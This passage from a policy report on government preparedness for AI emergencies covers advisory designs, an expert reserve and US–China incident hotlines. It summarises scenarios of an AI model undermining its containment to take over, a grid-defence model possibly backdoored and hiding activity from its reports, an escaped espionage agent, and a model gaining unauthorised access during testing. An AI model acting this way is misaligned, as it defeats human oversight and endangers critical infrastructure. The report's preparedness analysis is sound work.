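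But something that players say is missing may already exist without their knowing it. The players who started from a general list of critical sectors wanted something more precise, and the Secretary of Homeland Security already keeps a list of infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic. The players may have found that list inadequate or not known about it. Researchers should check which before recommending that the government write another one. If senior officials do not know about the list, a one-page briefing would take much less work than writing a new one.

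Under UK government guidance, exercises should test plans, procedures and skills, and officials should have a system for learning from the results. Most of the AI exercises could not test a plan because the players had none. RAND intends to run Robot Insurgency again with more carefully developed options. In some runs players may identify the attacker quickly, and in others they may have better-protected infrastructure or a draft plan to criticise. If players who know the attacker still cannot agree on what to do, identifying the attacker faster may be less valuable than the first players thought. Someone in government will have to be responsible for acting on the results, since many recommendations from Britain's Exercise Cygnus had not been fully carried out when the Covid-19 pandemic arrived.

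## Should there be a standing AI adviser, an expert panel or a reserve?

Players in RAND's exercises wanted someone who could explain what a runaway AI might be trying to do. A government could get that expertise in four ways. It could appoint one senior AI adviser with direct access to the leader, or keep a standing panel of experts like Britain's SAGE. It could sign up outside specialists to call in during an emergency. Or it could add people who understand AI to its existing crisis teams. Governments can also combine these options, as Britain did when it had both SAGE and a personal AI adviser to the Prime Minister.

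### A proposal from 2024

Some of these ideas predate the 2026 incidents by two years. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and handle three hypothetical emergencies.

The most detailed scenario is a loss of control. A company uses its new model to speed up its AI research tenfold. Safety staff ask for a slower pace, but executives refuse because a less careful competitor might overtake them. The model proposes many of the security measures meant to contain it, and the researchers don't always understand why they should work. Eventually the model has enough computing power and influence to try to take over. In the theft scenario, a foreign state steals the weights of a similar model, probably with an insider's help. In the biological scenario, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months somebody finds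 a cheap way around its safeguards against helping to make weapons.

Wasil and colleagues thought the government could fail at detection, escalation or response. It might not hear about the danger, because developers' employees would see it first. An official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. Officials who understood the warning might still have no plan for responding.

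To improve detection, Wasil and colleagues proposed interviewing researchers at the leading developers regularly, perhaps every month, and placing government inspectors inside the companies. They also wanted a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency. A new AI emergency preparedness office would keep in touch with developers, write response plans and alert the President. They modelled it on the White House's pandemic office and wanted its staff to have experience in risk management, defence and emergency planning as well as AI.

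In the loss of control scenario, the government would have three tasks in the first 48 hours: stop development of the dangerous model, secure its weights, and bring AI experts together with national security experts. It is doubtful that the President can lawfully order a stop to development. The experts would meet sooner if officials had already chosen them and arranged their security clearances. For the other two scenarios, Wasil and colleagues focus mainly on prevention, because nobody can recall a model's weights once copies have spread.

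The US government has since acted on some of these proposals, although the overlap does not prove that officials were following the paper.

| Proposal in 2024 | Position in the United States in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' employees | No public programme |
| Hotline with AI specialists | The Super Intelligence Force is developing a reporting system |
| Inspectors inside companies | None known; outside investigators need an invitation |
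| AI emergency preparedness office | None announced |
| More expertise in government | Partly adopted: a June memorandum ordered AI training for national security staff |
| Response plans with agreed triggers | No public plan |
| Regular drills | Occasional exercises, but no public schedule |
| Protection of model weights | Partly adopted: the same memorandum ordered security partnerships with willing companies |
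| Clear division of responsibilities | No published lead agency for an AI incident |

The two partly adopted proposals are the easiest to carry out, because neither requires a company to do anything it dislikes. Under the White House memorandum of June 5, the security partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet employees and protecting data centres.

Model testing has also grown since 2024, but government testers still depend on voluntary access, a problem Wasil and colleagues warned about that year. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, the NSA has taken a key role in a new voluntary testing programme, and a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

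The biggest gap is still the lack of inspectors. In September 2026, Cilluffo and Sellers were still calling for independent evaluators inside the leading labs, with access comparable to an employee's and the freedom to publish safety findings. These evaluators would already know a developer's staff and systems when an emergency began. They would be useful under any of the four designs, because every adviser needs reliable facts.

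### One senior adviser

A single adviser can start work faster than anyone else. The leader makes one phone call to someone who already knows what the leader understands about AI. Harold Denton did this job for President Carter at Three Mile Island, but Carter chose him two days after the accident began. A standing adviser could be on the phone in the first hour and could have explained doubling times to the leader months earlier.

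The main weakness of a standing adviser is that there may be nobody else in the room who can spot their mistakes. An economist or a general can question an adviser's conclusions, but probably not a claim that a model is unable to copy itself. The adviser's other duties may also affect the advice. Mintz's *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President’s Plan* (2025) describes David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", as the lead architect of the administration's AI plan and an advocate of light regulation. A President is entitled to such an adviser on policy, but in an emergency the same person might have to recommend withdrawing products that they had spent a year promoting.

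The bias isn't always in the expected direction. By June 2026, Sacks had left that post and was among those warning that Anthropic's Fable 5 was dangerous. A leader still needs to know an adviser's views and investments, because they are harder to balance when only one person gives advice.

A single adviser can also be ill or on a plane, and the post can be vacant. Britain's had been empty for two months when attackers hit the pensions department in November. If an adviser can answer within an hour nine times out of ten, one emergency in ten will go without AI advice for at least the first hour. An equally available deputy would reduce that to one in a hundred, provided the two are not away for the same reason, such as a conference. A deputy from a different background would also give the leader a second opinion.

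### A standing expert panel

A panel can bring together people who study AI models, run power grids, investigate hackers and understand financial markets. Its members can challenge one another before their advice reaches the leader, and keep a record for investigators to examine later. SAGE shows that scientists will do this work for years, although its minutes left out disagreements and its experts were slow to study measures they thought ministers would reject.

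The difficulty with an expert panel is speed, although getting a few members on a call is easy enough. If a panel has 12 members and each independently has an even chance of being free within the hour, at least three will be available about 98% of the time. But those three may all specialise in the same subject, and a full panel needs longer to agree. The experts will also be guessing if the developer has not yet handed over its logs.

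A panel might therefore be most useful before an emergency. It could work out which hospitals and banks depend on a particular model, or test whether officials could withdraw that model in stages. During an incident, the chair and two or three members from an on-call rota could give the leader separate opinions, and the full panel could check their reasoning the next day.

A panel's independence depends on how the government sets it up. Members of an AI panel may fear being dismissed, as the whole Cyber Safety Review Board was, and would find it easier to give unwelcome advice if the law gave them fixed terms. But a law cannot make a president listen, and a panel that the president distrusts will soon have no influence.

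### A reserve of outside specialists

Most of the people who could investigate a misbehaving model work outside government. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 study from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the United States could bring them in during a crisis. It sorts these experts into eight groups, including people who test models, trace contaminated data, secure hardware or study how several AI agents interact.

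One of the study's scenarios shows why the government might need so many kinds of expert. Regional grid operators have installed an AI model to defend their networks. They notice small, unexplained changes in the flow of electricity, but the model's reports show nothing wrong. It has also stopped flagging a type of probe it used to detect. A week earlier, a foreign adversary with a history of developing cyberweapons invaded an American ally. The model may be helping an attacker, but disconnecting it would remove the operators' defence during a possible attack. Outside specialists would search the model for a hidden trigger and design a safe way for people to take over. The study lists six of its eight expert groups for this kind of emergency.

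#### Why ordinary hiring is too slow

The Institute for Law & AI identifies three promising ways for a federal agency to hire such people, each with a serious limitation.

| Hiring route | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the expert's employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | Appointees may not do work that regular employees already do |
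| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | No cost-sharing, which makes the gap in pay harder to close |

Even these fast routes routinely take three to six months. The June dispute over Anthropic's models lasted 18 days and the November outages lasted a week, so an expert whom an agency started to hire on the first day would have arrived too late for either.

Security clearances can take even longer. An American usually waits several months for a Secret clearance, and six months to more than a year for a Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence. Many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens and cannot get either. Past drug use can also exclude people, which the study considers a particular problem in Silicon Valley. It suggests granting more waivers and interim clearances. A government could also prepare a version of the evidence that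 experts without clearances may see, since a developer's logs often contain no state secrets.

Many specialists also own shares or stock options in an AI company, and few will sell them for a few weeks of public service. Restrictions on what they may do afterwards can last much longer than the service. Their employers may refuse to release them, because a company worried about its own models will want to keep its best security staff. Several agencies could compete for the same few people.

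The Institute for Law & AI also argues that permanently employing hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries would be prohibitively expensive, which seems overstated. At $300,000 each, 200 specialists would cost $60 million a year in salaries, less than CNAS's figure for the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The most sought-after researchers would cost far more, but limits on federal pay look like a bigger obstacle than the total bill. The study argues more convincingly that AI changes so quickly that people outside government usually have the most current knowledge. A reserve is also cheaper when emergencies are rare. If the same 200 people trained and served for 25 of the year's 250 working days, their salaries would total about $6 million.

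#### How a reserve could work

The Institute for Law & AI recommends a national reserve corps of experts who have passed background checks in advance and train together. Members would receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The institute says the corps could be based in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The White House would offer the shortest route to the President. The testing centre's staff already know the developers, so they might be better at choosing reservists and keeping their skills up to date.

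The study also proposes "zero-hour" contracts, under which the government pays a company or research group to keep experts ready. These contracts would avoid some of the hiring rules, but officials would have to sign them well before a crisis. Britain or a smaller country could use them without building a large corps of its own.

Suppose a reserve has three people in each of the eight groups, and each person has an even chance of being available on a given night, with a valid clearance and no conflict of interest. The chance of finding at least one person in a particular group is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. The chance of finding someone in all six groups that the power grid emergency requires is 0.875⁶, or about 45%. With seven people in each group, 56 in total, this chance rises to about 95%.

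The even chance is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that each person's availability is independent of the others'. But a conflict of interest could rule out everyone from one company at once, so a useful reserve would need people from many employers, including universities and nonprofits.

#### The American reserve

The United States has started to build something similar. In a memorandum of June 5, the White House told the Office of Personnel Management to "initiate efforts" within 120 days to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), its members will be "top non-governmental experts". The memorandum does not specify the reserve's size or pay, who may call it up, or whom its members would advise.

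The 120 days ended on October 3. On December 1, the personnel agency briefly published a draft recruitment page, then removed it. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots and first reported the story, which Wolfram (2026) summarises in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*. A spokesperson told the newspaper that staff had published the page by mistake but that the page reflected the President's order. The agency may already have met its deadline, since the memorandum required it only to begin by then.

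According to Wolfram, volunteers would keep their regular jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. His article carries a notice that he may have used AI to prepare it, so this detail needs confirmation. The draft page described a broader role, helping "federal leaders" understand where advanced models are reliable and where they fail, and the memorandum covers national security work across the government. A reserve that serves only the Pentagon might never advise the President or the civilian agencies that help hospitals and power companies.

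Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If the reserve accepts only people who already have a clearance, it can start sooner but will miss many of the best researchers. Members would probably become "special government employees", a temporary status. Its use by DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, drew heavy ethics scrutiny. Officials said reservists would never advise on matters involving their own employers, and according to the draft page, the agency was still working on conflict-of-interest rules.

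The employer rule is sensible, but it removes the people who know the model best. If an OpenAI system escaped, reservists from OpenAI would have to step aside, and some of those left would work for rivals that could profit from harsh advice. If the President wanted to know whether to suspend a kind of testing that the whole industry uses, the rule could disqualify much of the reserve. That question could easily arise, since Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to three companies during testing, and Cilluffo and Sellers note similar disclosures involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

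An engineer from the affected company can still join the call as the company's representative, as long as everyone knows who the engineer works for. The government's own adviser should come from outside the company.

Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, warned that strict rules apply even to unpaid government roles. "It has been tried, and it has been difficult," he told The Washington Sun. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists said the government needed more than the "band aid" of outside advisers. More than a thousand employees have left CISA under the current administration, but a volunteer who arrives on Friday night will need someone inside the agency to explain which systems are at risk and who can disconnect them.

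Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* objects that Congress has neither funded nor authorised the reserve, so a new president could easily end it. The group wants Congress to create the reserve in the annual defence bill. It also wants members' clearances processed in advance and special pay for permanent AI staff. Waiting for Congress would have delayed the start, but specialists may hesitate to go through a background check for a programme that could soon disappear.

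### No new body

The existing crisis system has rooms, secure telephones and night staff, and its officials know who can give orders and how to reach the leader. A new organisation would have to learn this, perhaps during its first emergency. It is much simpler to add the science adviser, the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA to the list of people the White House calls automatically, and to train duty officers to recognise a serious AI incident.

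The June memorandum takes a step in this direction by requiring an AI curriculum for relevant national security staff. The government is also hiring engineers through the US Tech Force, a two-year programme. About 500 had joined agencies by mid-November, as Robles (2026) reports in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. That is a useful number of technically skilled people, but many may know little about advanced AI models, and they will take their knowledge with them when their terms end.

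A serious drawback of gradual improvement is that each department may add AI staff for its own purposes and leave the President with several partial answers. On the imagined Friday night in Washington, no official was responsible for connecting the electricity company's call with the developer's. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre. Fusion centres generally seat people from several agencies together to compare reports, so one for AI could connect the two calls within minutes. It would be a new body, but a small one that the existing committees could use.

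Officials can have a stake in an incident even if they have no ties to AI companies. In another scenario from the Institute for Law & AI, US intelligence agencies build an AI agent for espionage. It escapes during a test, spreads through classified networks and seeks computing power in Europe, Russia and China. The people who best understood the agent would work for the agencies that had lost control of it. The president would need an adviser from outside those agencies, and existing procedures would probably not provide one quickly.

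### How the designs compare

The ratings below are judgments, because no government has publicly tested all four designs in an AI emergency.

| Design | Speed | Independence | Breadth of view | Access to the leader | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior adviser | Minutes, if available | Weak; the leader can dismiss the adviser | Narrow | Direct | Weak; the advice is usually private |
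| Standing panel | Hours or days | Good, if members have fixed terms | Wide | Through the chair | Good, if the panel keeps and eventually publishes records |
| Reserve | Hours for people who are cleared and on call; otherwise months | Mixed, because members have outside employers | Wide, but conflicts of interest can leave gaps | Usually through an agency | Unclear until the government says who directs it |
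| Existing machinery | Minutes to hours | Free of company ties, but loyal to departments | Depends on who is invited | Already established | Clearest; officials answer for their departments |

Cilluffo and Sellers warn about new titles without authority, but their warning applies mainly to regulating developers. The choice between a standing adviser, an expert panel and a reserve matters more for advice, because it affects who speaks to the leader first and what other interests that person has.

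The adviser and the reserve also complement each other. Reservists could read the thousand transcripts that an adviser has no time for, and the adviser could take their findings to the president, whom they might be unable to reach themselves. A president could have reservists report to the adviser during an emergency, with a senior official from the existing machinery on the same call to challenge the adviser's recommendation.

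### Facts that would favour one design

The choice depends mostly on how much time leaders will usually have. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the weaknesses in cryptography before anyone was known to have exploited them, so a panel could have spent several days debating how to respond. A panel's breadth is worth the delay if most serious cases are like that, but if more of them resemble an AI agent spreading through a power company's systems at midnight, the leader needs an adviser or a well-prepared duty officer.

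The choice also depends on whether leaders in 2026 lacked expertise or ignored it. The Commerce Department's testing centre appears to have had little influence on the June export order. If that was typical, a reserve would produce more findings for the White House to overlook, and a trusted adviser would do more good. If nobody close to the President could interpret the evidence, a reserve and an adviser might both help. Outsiders know too little about Trump's briefings to tell which problem was worse.

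The case for a reserve depends on how many suitable people the government already has. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that each agency list its AI security experts, their skills and their clearances. If the lists include a hundred capable people at the NSA and the national laboratories, agencies may only need a procedure for lending them to one another. If most of the eight groups are empty, the government will need outside help.

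An unannounced drill could test whether a reserve would work. Officials could call every member at 10 p.m. on a Friday and count how many answered, held a valid clearance and could legally work on an incident at a particular company. They could repeat the drill for a different company, because the members' conflicts of interest would differ. The results would be useful to the Super Intelligence Force. Its report is due in February and will reportedly cover how Washington should respond to AI incidents, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

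## What can a hotline between governments do?

Suppose experts tell a president that an escaped American model has reached computers in China. The president then has to decide whether to tell Beijing. With an incident channel, a line the governments have agreed to use for urgent warnings about AI incidents, the president can warn Beijing within hours. Companies also need a line to their own government, but that line serves a different purpose.

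The simplest use of a hotline is to warn the other side. If the White House tells Beijing which software flaw the agent exploits, Chinese engineers can repair it before the agent arrives. The White House can also use the line to deny responsibility for an attack or, more awkwardly, to admit that the system is American but say that nobody ordered it to attack. It can ask for help, since officials in Washington cannot disconnect a server in Shanghai. A call may also persuade the other side not to retaliate until investigators know who was responsible, the question that troubled RAND's players most.

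A government's denial that it launched an attack is weak evidence, because a guilty government would deny it too. Suppose an adviser thinks there is an even chance that China was behind an attack. If an innocent China would always deny it, and a guilty China would do so nine times out of ten, the denial lowers the probability of guilt only from 50% to 47%. Evidence that the White House can check is much stronger. If an innocent China could supply convincing server logs eight times out of ten, and a guilty one could fake them only once in ten, receiving the logs lowers the probability to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a leader should ask for evidence that can be checked on the first call.

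### The US–China channel

In New York on September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng a notification system for AI incidents that threatened national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI talks as part of wider consultations on trade and the economy.

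Beijing was slow to confirm an emergency line with the United States on AI safety. When a reporter asked on September 24 whether China had agreed to one, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun suggested asking the "competent department" without naming it, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

The agreement came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official versions, which are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where China's State Council wrote "AI". It also promised the next exchange "by" November, while the State Council promised it "in" November.

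Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text suggests otherwise. The wording hardly matters as long as the two governments mean the same thing by "incident", but Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House's fact sheet does not define the word.

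#### Does it work yet?

There is no public sign that the channel was operating by early December. On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two governments had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert.

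Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention the incident channel. Governments can test a line without announcing it, so this omission is only weak evidence that the channel has not been tested. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

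Neither government has said who would answer, what would trigger a call or how soon a reply would be due. Bessent gave the best clue to the trigger when he described prompt notices about serious incidents involving each country's own models. Read literally, his description covers an American agent loose in Chinese networks. It might also cover a criminal gang in a third country running a Chinese model that anyone can download, although Beijing might know no more about that than Washington.

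Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a clearer trigger in October. Her proposed hotline would carry news of a major malfunction, a loss of control or another serious incident that threatened either country's security, according to Prokerala's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Duty officers would still need a threshold for "serious", but they would know that an AI escaping control counts.

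Bessent and He, who negotiated the channel, are poor candidates to answer it because they deal with trade and finance and neither runs a crisis centre. The Situation Room would be the natural place to take calls on the American side. In China, how quickly a warning could reach Xi would depend a good deal on which office answered.

The two governments may also have two lines to choose from. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's foreign ministry said in September that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. If an AI agent broke into a naval base, each government could reasonably expect the other to use a different line.

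### What earlier lines achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up a direct link. It was a teletype circuit rather than a telephone line. Each leader would write in his own language, which gave the other side an exact text to translate and discuss. The memorandum also required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Most current rules for reporting AI incidents have no such requirement.

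The link was first used in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Robert McNamara, then Defense Secretary, later recalled that a duty officer telephoned him to say that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted the President. The link had been open for nearly four years and McNamara was responsible for the American end, but he learned that it was in the Pentagon only when he asked why the officer was calling him.

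The hotline soon proved useful. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson revealed almost nothing sensitive, and the Soviets could check his explanation against what the aircraft did next.

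In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three links for cyber incidents. National response teams would exchange technical information. Officials could send urgent questions through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had handled arms control notifications since 1988. A telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official on Russia's Security Council. The coordinator's post no longer exists, which shows the risk of tying a line to one job.

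The Obama administration used the second of these links on October 31, 2016, to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. According to a 2017 Washington Post investigation, Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied the accusation. The link delivered the message but could not ensure that Russia would answer in time or truthfully.

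Hotlines between the United States and China have a worse record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The two presidents had agreed on a secure telephone link two years earlier. A military line followed in 2008. It allows 48 hours for a response, and US officials have complained that sometimes nobody picks up, according to *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’ that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026). In 2023, after the United States shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon, Beijing declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

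But Chinese officers do sometimes talk. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the senior American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, and told him that none was coming. The two men already had a working relationship, and there was no incident that China wanted to protest. After the bombing and the balloon, China refused to talk as a form of protest.

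| Line | Who communicates | Time allowed for a reply | Record in emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow, 1963 | The leaders, through duty operators | No fixed limit, but prompt delivery to the leader | Helped to prevent a misunderstanding in 1967 |
| US–Russia cyber links, 2013 | Technical teams, notification centres and two senior officials | Not public | Carried a warning in 2016; a denial came after the election |
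| US–China military line, 2008 | Senior defence officials | 48 hours | Beijing declined a call in 2023 |
| US–China AI channel, agreed in 2026 | Not public | Not public | No publicly known use |

Practice and staffing explain part of the difference. Operators on the Moscow link have exchanged test messages around the clock, so they would notice a fault before a crisis. The nuclear centres send routine notifications, so staff on each side are used to hearing from the other. Both links also carry text, which is better than speech for sending a server address or the name of a software flaw.

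The 48-hour limit would be too long for a fast AI incident. At the doubling rate assumed earlier, an intrusion would be hundreds of times larger by the time the 48 hours ran out. A better rule would require staff to acknowledge a message within minutes and send a first answer within an hour or two, even if only to say that they were still investigating.

### Preparing the leader for a call

If the American agent in the imagined Friday night scenario has also entered a Chinese port's network by 3 a.m. in Washington, the President needs to hear from several people before calling Xi. The intelligence director should say how sure the agencies are that the agent acted without orders. A model specialist should explain how it spreads and how Chinese engineers could recognise it. The State Department's China experts can predict how Xi might take the news, and a lawyer should check what the President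 may disclose. The National Security Adviser then has to turn their advice into one request, such as disconnecting a list of servers.

The developer's engineers should be available to answer questions but stay off the line, because Xi could mistake a company executive's estimate for an American promise.

#### Is it really Beijing?

Officials can no longer be sure who is calling just because they recognize the voice. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable reported by The Washington Post. An escaped AI agent could also be inside the networks that carry the call.

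The simplest protection against an impostor is to treat an unexpected call as a request to talk, end it, and call back on the agreed line. Staff can then confirm the message by a second route, such as the embassy. The 1963 memorandum set out a stronger method, in which each side delivered encryption keys to the other through the embassies, so only someone holding the right key could send a readable message. Such keys are secure if nobody steals or reuses them, and they don't depend on the kind of mathematics in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in December.

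Advisers must check the caller's authority as well. A genuine Chinese ministry official may still not know what Xi has decided. The President's staff should ask whether the message comes from Xi, from the government or only from the official's own agency.

#### How much to say about the model

Some facts, such as which servers the agent uses and what its traffic looks like, are easy to share because the other side needs them to defend itself. Other information would do little to stop this agent but would help a rival build or misuse a similar system, including the model's weights, its training methods and the details of how its safeguards failed.

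It is harder to decide whether to share information that would help China respond but could also harm American interests. Chinese officials would want to know whether the agent can find new flaws by itself, so they can judge whether repairing one flaw is enough, but the answer would also reveal how far the American developer has advanced. Naming the flaw that the agent exploits would help the port, but China's own hackers could use the information against American companies that had not yet repaired it. One compromise is to immediately tell Chinese officials which product to disconnect, warn American users at the same time, and send the technical details a few hours later.

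Export controls could complicate sending detailed technical advice to Beijing over a hotline, so lawyers should decide before an incident whether it requires special permission. Officials could also draft messages in advance with blanks for the facts, including one that admits responsibility, which would be hard to write for the first time during an incident.

### Is a line without trust only a symbol?

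A good deal of history supports the sceptics, as do current politics. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two countries had built trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thought the channel could easily be set up but questioned whether the governments would use it effectively. Without agreed triggers, either government could stay silent and later insist that the incident was not serious enough to report.

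Officials also fear helping a rival. On September 8 the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through "malicious campaigns", probably with Beijing's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. In November Bessent said America's technological lead was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who believes that will be reluctant to explain to Beijing how an American model escaped control. Chinese officials have their own reason to stay silent, because admitting a loss of control would strengthen the case in Washington for tighter chip restrictions.

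Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, gave the best answer when he argued that the two governments don't need to trust each other first, as long as they accept that they share certain vulnerabilities. He wanted named contacts, agreed classes of incident, and emergency procedures. The Moscow link supports his argument, since Kennedy and Khrushchev set it up within a year of nearly going to war. The argument works best for warnings, because Chinese engineers can search their own networks for the agent whether or not they believe the White House. It works less well for denials, which are much harder to check.

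*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a related reply in its title. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, similarly told the Associated Press that working-level contact could make stable relations more durable than personal diplomacy between the leaders could. The planned dialogue could provide some of that contact. Bessent expects the two sides to compare how they test models before release, and people who have done that together would find it easier to discuss a strange log file during an incident.

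Politics may limit the dialogue, though. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". At Shenzhen, Xi called for joint work on AI security risks while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both positions are compatible with an alert line, which needs no global rules.

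A government can also suspend an established channel during a dispute. China suspended several military talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. The United States and China should therefore agree to keep the AI channel open during disputes and to test it every day. They could also use it for minor incidents. A missed test would alert officials to a problem before a crisis.

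A hotline doesn't help if the government has nothing to report. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have called the White House the day after the break-in became public, and the White House could have truthfully answered that it didn't know. Harjani identified the private sector as the missing part of the US–China plan.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France promoted. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

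A direct warning from OpenAI could save the French president or the Canadian prime minister the hours that news might take to arrive through Washington. But the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta, so an alert under it would not automatically reach the two governments with the most power over the leading developers. If an unreleased Google model broke into a French hospital's network during a test, the Paris Call would not oblige Google to warn anyone, and President Macron's advisers might first hear about it from the hospital.
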